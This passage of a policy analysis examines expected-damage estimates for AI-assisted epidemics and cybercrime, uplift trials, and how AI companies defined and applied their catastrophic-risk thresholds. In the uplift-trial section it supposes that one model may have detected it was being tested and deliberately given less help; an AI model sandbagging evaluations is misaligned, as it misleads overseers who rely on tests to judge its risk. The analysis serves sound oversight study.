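But the increase matters more for a threshold than the level does, and there the agreement is weaker. The difference between the medians is 12,000 deaths for Righetti, 6,000 for all the reviewers and only 2,000 for the experts. (The difference between two medians isn't quite the same as the median of each person's difference, so these figures are approximate.)

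Individuals also disagreed more than the medians show. For several inputs, one reviewer's whole 90 per cent range lay above another's. The experts' median range for deaths with the model was 500 to 550,000 a year. Uncertainty grew at each step of the estimate, from a factor of about ten for the number of people capable of an attack to a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths, the quantity that a damage threshold uses.

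The reviews also weren't fully independent, because the reviewers had read Righetti's figures and reasoning, which may have drawn their answers towards his. He deliberately chose experts with different views, but there were only six. He also compared his estimates for a more severe scenario, in which AI helps attackers find more dangerous viruses, with a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters who hadn't seen his estimates. The results were roughly similar, but this is only a partial check because he had used the same survey to set some of his inputs.

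### Cybercrime and $67.9 billion

Cybercrime happens every day, so one might expect better numbers. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in damage from cyberattacks. They divide the attacks into ten types, which fall into five levels of sophistication:

| Attacks | Average harm per success | Yearly harm without AI | Added by the model |
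|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $10,000 to $20,000 | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $250,000 to $550,000 | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against larger firms | $4 million | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks on well-defended organisations and software suppliers | $50 million to $500 million | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
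| Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole country | $3 billion to $10 billion | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |

For one type of phishing, they start with 80 million attempts a year, of which 10 per cent succeed and cause $10,000 in damage each. They assume that the model adds 20 per cent more attempts and that 12 per cent of the new ones succeed. The added damage is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. The calculation leaves the success rate of existing criminals unchanged. If the model also raised that rate from 10 to 12 per cent, it would add another $16 billion.

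The $500 billion baseline, with a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, comes from an earlier paper that compared 27 estimates of global cybercrime. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many never report a loss, and the FBI doesn't cover the whole world. Every figure in the table is proportional to the baseline, so uncertainty about the baseline alone means the added harm could be anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion.

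The division into types is even less secure. Anterola and colleagues chose the number of attempts, success rates and costs so that the ten types would add up to $500 billion, and they describe these inputs as illustrative. The two simplest levels of attack account for $49.65 billion, or 73 per cent, of the added harm, but the authors describe this dominance as a modelling choice rather than a finding. They also leave out defensive uses of AI, although it can help banks and email providers stop these attacks. If AI prevented half of the added harm from simple attacks, total added harm would fall to $43.1 billion.

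The capability test affects only a small part of the estimated damage. The test is a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. Mythos Preview managed it in 6 attempts out of 10, so the authors assumed it would succeed against larger firms 60 per cent of the time. A model that never completed the network would still add $49.9 billion a year on their figures. A damage limit of $1 billion would therefore catch both models, even though only one can carry out a whole intrusion.

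Even the 60 per cent figure is in doubt. When the authors multiply estimates for the separate stages of such an attack, they get 8.4 per cent, and they leave the discrepancy as an open question. Using the lower figure would cut the estimated added harm to larger firms from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

With public access, the total stays above $1 billion whichever baseline one uses. It would fall below that only if the model increased attacks by a fraction of 1 per cent, rather than the 10 to 20 per cent that the authors assume for most types. But $1 billion is only 0.2 per cent of the $500 billion that cybercrime supposedly costs already. Almost any popular tool that speeds up office work might add that much, so a limit this low would do little to help a regulator identify unusually dangerous models.

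The harder decision is whether a developer can safely offer the model to selected customers. Anterola and colleagues estimate the added harm at $0.32 billion if the developer checks customers' identities and monitors what they do, compared with $39.3 billion for a public service with ordinary safety filters. To keep the harm below $1 billion, the safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows. They don't know whether any company achieves this, and they give no source for their exposure factors. They present the 1.5 per cent as a target for auditors to check, which is probably its best use.

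### Why the annual total doesn't fit California's law

Anterola and colleagues compare their estimate with $1 billion because California's law uses that figure. They acknowledge the comparison is loose, since the law sets a damage floor for a single incident and they calculated expected harm over a year. Their inputs put the cost of each of the 1.92 million extra phishing successes at $10,000, so none comes near the floor, like the small frauds considered earlier.

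Only the bottom level of the table contains attacks that cost more than $1 billion on average. Together these add about $10 million a year to the total, less than a thousandth of the $67.9 billion. The inputs imply that the model adds roughly a 1 in 380 chance each year that an attack of this kind succeeds. That is the figure to put to California's regulators, who would then have to decide whether a 1 in 380 chance is a "material" risk. (It omits smaller attacks that turn out far worse than average, and not all of the harm would count as property damage.)

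Righetti makes a similar comparison when he concludes that the added deaths in his scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. That definition doesn't include probability, so an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people qualifies however unlikely it is, and nobody needs to calculate the expected deaths.

### No number for biology

Anterola and colleagues decline to estimate the damage from biological attacks. For cybercrime, an analyst can check estimates of the number of attacks, their success rate and their cost against at least some records. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are almost no records for checking any of the three, however carefully experts make their guesses.

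They describe what a trigger might look like if the evidence improved. Experts would estimate a range for the model's effect on each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The trigger would apply if, in at least a tenth of the simulation runs, the model raised the attack's overall chance of success by more than a factor fixed in advance, such as two. Most of that increase would have to come from the physical stages, not from planning.

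Righetti therefore agrees with Anterola and colleagues on the formula and on how weak the evidence is, but they disagree about whether to publish a number anyway. Righetti argues that AI companies will decide whether to release their models in any case, so they may as well see what their assumptions imply. This is persuasive for a discussion inside a company or an agency, but less so for a legal trigger, since a developer could replace one or two of his inputs with equally defensible ones of its own and get an answer ten times lower.

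Even for cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues base the trigger on capability rather than on their damage estimate. They propose stronger safeguards once a model can complete the simulated network at all, with a fixed computing budget and enough attempts to rule out a fluke. They say this threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed. For models that automate AI research, they measure the speed of progress instead of damage. Their threshold is five times the earlier rate for at least three months, on an index that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the earlier rate.

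### What the uplift trials measured

Experiments on the three terms in N × P × h have mostly been about P. In Anthropic's planning trial, described earlier, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average and people with only the internet scored 25 per cent, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. These scores are marks for a written plan, not probabilities of carrying out the attack, so 2.53 doesn't measure the increase in P. A plan with one fatal mistake could still get a good mark.

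The comparison group's score also limits the ratio. If that group scores 25 per cent, even a perfect model can show at most a fourfold uplift, and if it scores 50 per cent, at most a twofold uplift. Anterola and colleagues report a ratio of 1.82 for the same model from Anthropic's trials with experts, and 1.97 for its successor, Opus 4.5. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The changes may be noise, because the trials were small, or the newer model may have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

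The laboratory trial mentioned earlier came closer to measuring real success. Hong and co-authors, who reported it in 2026, set 153 novices practical tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. Four of the 77 novices with AI models from mid-2025 completed the tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent), so the apparent disadvantage of having AI is a difference of only one person.

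The trial had too few successes to show that the models made no difference. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The trial is therefore good evidence that those models don't give novices an uplift of 10 points, the figure in Righetti's scenario. An uplift of 5 points is still quite possible, and if deaths rise in proportion, that would mean 6,000 deaths a year on Righetti's figures.

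No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published, though newer models know much more. Anterola and colleagues cite a test of practical virology knowledge on which leading models score about 52 per cent and human experts about 22 per cent. Nobody knows how much of this knowledge carries over to a novice's laboratory work. They also expect automated laboratories to take over some of the manual work, so a reassuring result from 2025 may soon be out of date.

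Neither trial provides evidence about N. Researchers can give volunteers a task, but they can't ethically test whether access to a good model makes more people decide to attack. In Righetti's calculation, the number of people who decide to attack matters as much as their ability, since doubling either one doubles the risk.

### What rough estimates can settle

Supporters of damage estimates can accept nearly all of this, but they would reply that even a rough estimate shows which risks are larger and which assumptions people disagree about. If a company says its model provides no "significant" help, the claim is hard to dispute because it is so vague. If the company says that one science graduate in 33 million would try to start an epidemic each year, a critic can propose a different number and work out how the estimate changes.

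The reply is strongest when the risks differ greatly. Righetti points out that terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. Raising the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 300,000 by half a percentage point would add 1,500 expected deaths a year. Attacks with non-contagious agents would have to become far more common to match that. Someone could change several inputs by a factor of ten and still conclude that contagious agents deserve more attention.

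Rankings are much less reliable when the estimates are close. Righetti's $100 billion for epidemics is more than the $67.9 billion for cybercrime, but the medians of his six experts imply only about $17.5 billion. Using means puts epidemics far ahead again. The two estimates also concern different models, one imaginary and one real. A regulator who had to choose between these dangers would learn little from the dollar figures.

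Whether an estimate is good enough to trigger a control therefore depends on where the limit is. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred is still useful if the limit is far outside its range. In Righetti's scenario, even the low end of the experts' range rises from 58 deaths a year to 500, so a limit of 100 additional deaths would probably be crossed. A limit of 10,000 would fall in the middle of the range, and the company and its critics could each defend their answer about whether it had been crossed.

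Lowering the limit makes that decision easier but the matching capability harder to test. On Righetti's figures, 10 percentage points of uplift add 12,000 deaths a year, so 100 deaths correspond to less than a tenth of a point. A trial would need more than 200,000 people in each group to detect such a small change from a baseline of 1 per cent, and Hong and co-authors had fewer than 80. A regulator who chose the stricter limit would have to act on much weaker evidence, such as test scores and expert opinion, or assume that any capable model had crossed the limit until the developer showed otherwise.

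## What happened when companies applied their own thresholds

AI companies have had to decide whether real models crossed their thresholds, using evidence about as uncertain as the estimates for epidemics and cybercrime. A company writes the threshold, tests its own model and announces the result. Outsiders can check that result only if they have a clear definition of what counts as crossing the threshold and enough published evidence to compare with it.

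### What the policies say

The table gives each company's threshold for helping people with limited skills or resources. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta come from policies they published in 2025, and Anthropic's comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The dates matter because companies revise these policies often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

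| Policy | Who gets what help | Damage required | Cyber threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Novices get "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | None in the threshold itself | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources get uplift in CBRN scenarios | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | Yes |
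| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | People of low or moderate skill get known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact | A catastrophic outcome, with no figure | Yes |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | People with a basic technical background get significant help in making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | No |

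OpenAI is the only one of the four companies that defines severe harm in numbers (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). It uses those numbers to choose which dangers to track, but its biological and chemical threshold doesn't require a novice's weapon to be able to kill thousands.

DeepMind does put damage into the threshold, but without a number, and the phrase can be read in two ways. It could mean expected harm from severe events, or expected harm that is itself severe. Suppose a model adds a 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people, and "severe" means thousands of deaths, as it does for OpenAI. The model adds expected harm from a severe attack, but that expected harm is only 50 deaths a year, which isn't severe. On the second reading, the yearly chance would have to reach 40 per cent before the model added even 2,000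 expected deaths. Reviewers of a DeepMind safety case, a written argument that a model is safe enough to use, had to define "severe harm" themselves.

Meta's strictest level applies when a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a competitor's model already offers the same help, Meta's model arguably does not uniquely enable the attack. With this changing baseline, discussed earlier, each company can cite the others' models to argue that its own falls below the threshold.

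OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to the consensus that the Frontier Model Forum described in its biosafety brief, since both start with novices and known weapons. But OpenAI compares its models with a baseline of tools from 2021, while Anthropic's testers use a baseline of tools from 2023.

### Acting as if a model had crossed

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards because it could not show that the model was far enough below a capability threshold. In such cases, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), which reports on the model's tests and safeguards, the evidence that left the company in doubt included the planning trials, probing by experts, long virology tasks and knowledge questions.

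OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to be cautious.

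OpenAI's explanation doesn't quite match the framework. The threshold there depends on whether a novice could create a known threat, and its wording doesn't mention severe harm. A model that helped someone make a crude poison might cross the threshold as written but not as OpenAI described it. OpenAI didn't have to choose between the two versions, because it switched on the safeguards anyway.

Outsiders can partly check this kind of precaution. They can't establish whether a model gives "significant" help, but they can ask the product some questions and see whether it blocks them. But the company still decides whether it is in doubt, and it is probably less willing to admit doubt when the required precaution is more burdensome. Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters blocked some questions and annoyed some biologists. If the thresholds had required them to withhold the models altogether, both companies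 would have had a much stronger incentive to feel sure that their models fell below the thresholds.

Anthropic has since loosened its rules on pausing when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company still promises to delay in some cases, for example when it has a highly capable model and a significant lead over its competitors.

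The worry about competition is reasonable, but acting on it makes a threshold less informative. An outsider who learns that a model has crossed one now has to check the rest of the policy, and what competitors are doing, to find out whether anything will stop.

### From four weapon types to two

The threshold Anthropic applied to Opus 4 listed all four kinds of CBRN weapon and set no minimum damage. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. It also limited the threshold for known weapons to those with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so the threshold combined a list with a damage test. OpenAI had made a similar cut in April 2025, when it kept biology and chemistry among the dangers it tracks and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a category for further research.

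Anthropic reasoned about expected harm. It had limited its first filters for Opus 4 to biological weapons because it thought these weapons accounted for most of the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) discusses each danger by its likelihood and magnitude. It calculates in a footnote that if sabotage by AI models made a global catastrophe 50 per cent more likely, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe. But the overall ratings are phrases such as "very low but not negligible", so a reader can't tell how much more expected harm Anthropic attributes to a virus than to a nerve agent.

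Anthropic's tests follow the same priorities. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, lists automated tests of virology, genetic sequences and the design of biological molecules. The company did not run a dedicated trial in which chemical weapons experts probed the model. Instead, it relied on earlier results for Claude Mythos Preview, its more capable model from April. Experts had found that model good at summarising the chemical literature but prone to errors that would make an attempt fail. Anthropic also kept some chemical filters.

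The damage wording may exclude chemical weapons almost entirely. Anthropic's separate threshold for novel weapons lists both chemical and biological weapons, but a footnote limits it to those that could have consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and no chemical attack has come close to that scale.

The threshold for known weapons has no such comparison. The policy says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Most people would call a sarin attack that killed 500 people a catastrophe, but it would fall far short of those examples. Anthropic's chemical filters suggest that it does not read the term that narrowly, but if it wanted to drop them, it could cite its own policy in support.

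Narrowing the list seems defensible because a contagious agent could do much more damage. Because the list names the weapons, anyone who compares the old and new versions can see which were dropped, whereas it is much harder to see what the word "catastrophic" has excluded.

### A threshold that many models met

In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher threshold for weapons programmes with more expertise, and in version 3 it rewrote the threshold to cover novel weapons. The rewritten threshold covered AI systems that could "significantly help threat actors", such as teams with moderate resources and expert backing, to make or obtain weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. When Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had to say whether the model had crossed this threshold.

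Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and choosing which hypotheses to pursue. But the company conceded that "under a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help by making such teams more productive in general. It said that this reading did not match the risks it was worried about, and that it would probably revise the policy.

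A chatbot that summarises papers and fixes computer code helps any research team, including a malicious one. If that help were enough to cross a threshold, every useful model would cross it, and the threshold couldn't be used to identify the dangerous ones. Anthropic also reasoned that the lower threshold already covers the guidance of a typical expert, so the higher one would be meaningless if a model could cross it by giving the same guidance. Its testers therefore looked for something closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert.

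The revision came in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026, two days before Anthropic published the Opus 4.8 system card. That card prints the two texts next to each other, and they differ in every part:

| Part of the threshold | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "A well-resourced team", such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
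| Help | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
| Task | "Create/obtain and deploy" a weapon | Complete "the end-to-end agent design and deployment" |
| Baseline | Not stated | A team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, in a world with only the AI models of 2023 |
| Damage | "Far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | "Comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" |

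The policy's changelog says that the new text "revises" the threshold to match the danger more closely. The Opus 4.8 card calls the change a clarification of what the company had always meant, and adds that the earlier arguments that models had not crossed the threshold would hold under either version.

*Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the system card on the website LessWrong, disputes that description. It calls the new text "strictly harder" to meet and another weakening of the policy. It mainly objects that a shortage of world-class specialists is only one of several barriers, and a model might help with the others. A well-funded state programme might manage with second-rate virologists. If it needed help with only part of the work, a model that could not do all of it would still make the difference. The reviewer does not think Opus 4.8 crosses the old threshold, but wants Anthropic to say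 openly if a model ever crosses the old threshold and not the new one.

The reviewer is right that this is a change and not a clarification. Replacing "help" with "substitute" excludes a model that makes a capable team twice as fast but can't replace its best scientist. The new threshold isn't "strictly harder" to meet, though, because the last row of the table shows that the required damage fell from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable to it. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19, would cross the new threshold and not the old one.

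That relaxation of the damage term, from "far beyond" to "comparable," seems to have had no practical effect. Neither Anthropic nor the reviewer discussed it, and nobody needed to recheck a result, because the determinations before and after the change depended on how good the models were at science.

Like the Supreme Court in Carol Anne Bond's case, Anthropic preferred a sensible reading to a literal one. Unlike the Court, Anthropic had written the rule it was interpreting, later rewrote it, and stood to gain from the outcome because it sold the models.

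### What the rewording changed

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the next release, Anthropic applied the new wording and again found that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

That sentence is very close to the text Anthropic had replaced a few weeks earlier. Under version 3.1, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors such as expert-backed teams to get a sufficiently destructive weapon. The quoted sentence omits how destructive the weapons would be, so it doesn't prove that Mythos 5 met the old definition, but it would have been much harder to explain why the model didn't meet it.

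The company's later determinations follow the same pattern:

| Model | Date | Known weapons | Novel or state-level weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could not rule out a crossing | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | "Hard to be confident"; safeguards applied | Not crossed, except on a literal reading |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Safeguards applied | Not crossed |
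| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, but less clearly |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Judged to have crossed | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |

The column for known weapons shows Anthropic's statements moving from doubt to a finding over sixteen months. By September, the company was saying plainly that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. No single release marks when its models crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had little reason to look for one because the safeguards were already in place. It explained in April that it may spend less effort determining whether a model has crossed the threshold once it has applied the safeguards. It has treated other models the same way, deploying Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a model with these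 capabilities, with the protections it had used for Opus 5.

In 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed a threshold and acted as if it had, but in 2026, when it was unsure whether Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold for novel weapons, it recorded that they had not. Its doubt may have differed in degree, since the company could have thought a crossing quite possible in 2025 and unlikely in 2026. But the older rule would have required it to show that the Mythos models were sufficiently far below the threshold, and "a much less clear judgment" doesn't sound like enough to show that.

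A finding that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold for novel weapons would have meant wider filters and some policy work, but would not in itself have kept the model off the market. Under Anthropic's current policy, a model that crosses this threshold gets protections at least as strong as those for known weapons, extended to more kinds of use. Anthropic also promises to identify the most worrying routes to novel weapons and advise policymakers on detecting them.

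### A cyber threshold and a missing one

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had new models that were unusually good at breaking into computers, but their policies led to different results. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having reached its "High" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in practice.

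Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Claude Mythos Preview to cross, but the company's account suggests that the model would have met OpenAI's. Without human help, it could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided not to release the model generally and instead gave it to a few partners for defensive work. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic states that this decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

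The company without a threshold therefore imposed the tighter restriction, while OpenAI made GPT-5.5 widely available with additional safeguards. A reader who knew only which model had crossed a threshold would have misjudged which one its developer considered too dangerous to sell.

Test scores also don't show which model was more capable. Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts at the 32-step simulated network are compatible with a true success rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. Another tester could report three in ten for the same model without contradicting that result, and a rival model that scored four or eight might be equally capable. Scores also depend on which version of a model the testers had and how much computing they allowed. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training and, for its biological tests, reports the best score among them, so a figure from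 an earlier snapshot can differ from the one in the system card. To rank GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, the same tester would have to run both on the same tasks, with the same amount of computing and many more than ten attempts.

In 2025, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to keep assessing but set no threshold for them. It said the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear, partly because defenders could use the same skills, and it expected to settle both in a future version of its policy. Version 3.4, published three months after Mythos Preview, still has no cyber threshold. The LessWrong reviewer finds this "more than a little nuts", even if it works out in practice.

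A company that restricts a model voluntarily can also decide to lift the restriction. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, nobody could have accused it of breaking its policy on cyberattacks. Anthropic handled the model cautiously, but outsiders had no written commitment to hold it to.

A general damage threshold might have covered the model without listing cyberattacks, depending on the amount of damage it required. For legal compliance, Anthropic uses a separate definition of catastrophic risk, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in financial damage. A serious cyberattack could easily reach the financial threshold. Anthropic's voluntary policy reserves the term for the most severe harms, and an attack could cause many billions of dollars in damage without threatening the stability of global systems. The company assesses the same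 model under both definitions, but only the voluntary one governs the thresholds in its own policy.

### What an outsider can check

System cards report many test scores, but few of them determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. For its tests of Opus 4.8, Anthropic set marks for "notable capability" in advance. The model scored 0.77 and 0.89 on two long virology tasks, where the mark was 0.80. It scored 0.47 on a test of practical virology questions, where human experts had averaged 0.22. It passed two of these three marks. But the policy doesn't specify that passing two marks, or even all three, means a model has crossed the threshold for known weapons, so nobody can work out Anthropic's determination from the scores.

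The threshold for novel weapons has the same problem. Anthropic tested how well models could analyse unpublished genetic sequences and design better ones, and compared their results with those of 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market. Opus 4.8 beat the 90th percentile of these people at predicting how sequences would behave, but did not reach the 75th percentile at designing them. The threshold doesn't specify which of these skills counts as "scarce human expertise", so it is unclear whether the model can substitute for it.

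For this reason Anthropic increasingly relies on people's judgment. It acknowledged in April that Mythos Preview scored too near the top of many of its most objective tests for the scores to be of much use. That left trends, reports from staff who used the model, and the opinions of a small number of experts. Outsiders can't repeat any of this. The most informative tests also use a version of the model without its safeguards, which Anthropic has good reasons not to share.

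A reviewer with inside access can check a company's claims more thoroughly. METR examined the automated research section of the February risk report, using unpublished material from Anthropic. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR says it does "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" that the risk was very low. This kind of check is useful but limited, because a reviewer can find a company's argument too weak without finding that the model has crossed a threshold. The review also did not cover weapons.

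Anthropic's current policy says outside reviewers must have access to the risk report with almost nothing removed. They assess whether its reasoning is sound and its information sufficient, and they may publish their disagreements. A third party also conducts an annual review, but only to check whether the company followed its procedures. Neither reviewer can overrule the company's determinations.

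Outsiders also need to know whether safeguards work once a company has switched them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months Anthropic did not apply its biological weapons filters to conversations with its contractors, which the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The risk was presumably lower because the contractors were not ordinary customers. But members of the public testing the ordinary product during those months would have found the filters in place, and learned about the gap only when the company reported it.

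Comparing companies' policies shows how common the problem is. The December 2025 study that gave OpenAI no marks for quantified risk tolerance scored twelve companies' frameworks, and none got more than 35 per cent. Companies generally failed to state how much risk they would accept, or at what capability they would pause development. The comparison doesn't solve the problem, because showing that a policy is vague doesn't establish whether a model has crossed its threshold.

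### Names, damage and "significantly"

In these episodes, companies had less discretion when thresholds named weapons than when they described damage. No company argued about whether a virus was a biological weapon. When Anthropic removed nuclear weapons or left out cyberattacks, anyone could see that from the text. The damage terms were mostly adjectives, such as "severe" or "catastrophic", and readers had to guess what they covered.

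Companies still had a great deal of discretion when they wrote the list. Leaving out cyberattacks mattered more in April 2026 than any dispute over the meaning of a weapon type, and because of that omission Anthropic did not have to make a determination at all. But the choice was public, so critics could object to it before the next model arrived.

The most contested term was "significant", which belongs to neither the weapon-list approach nor the expected-damage approach. With both Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, it was hard to decide how much help counted as significant. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the help more concretely, as the work of a specialist whom only a few hundred people could replace. Even if one disagrees with where Anthropic set the threshold, this description is an improvement because a critic can ask a specialist whether the model could do her job.

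None of the four companies has tried a damage threshold with a number in it, so their experience does not show that damage thresholds fail in practice. A limit such as 100 expected deaths a year would give outsiders something definite to dispute. But Anthropic's experience with its threshold for automated AI research suggests that a number would not end disagreement. That threshold is met when AI has doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could take its first wording to mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers, and chose the former.

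In July Anthropic had to revise the threshold again. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. AI has then doubled progress compared with what would have happened, but not compared with the past. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Expected damage is also measured against what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. A company applying a limit of 100 deaths would have to say whether a model crosses it when attacks stay level but would otherwise have fallen, and it would be better to write down the answer before the company has a model ready to release.
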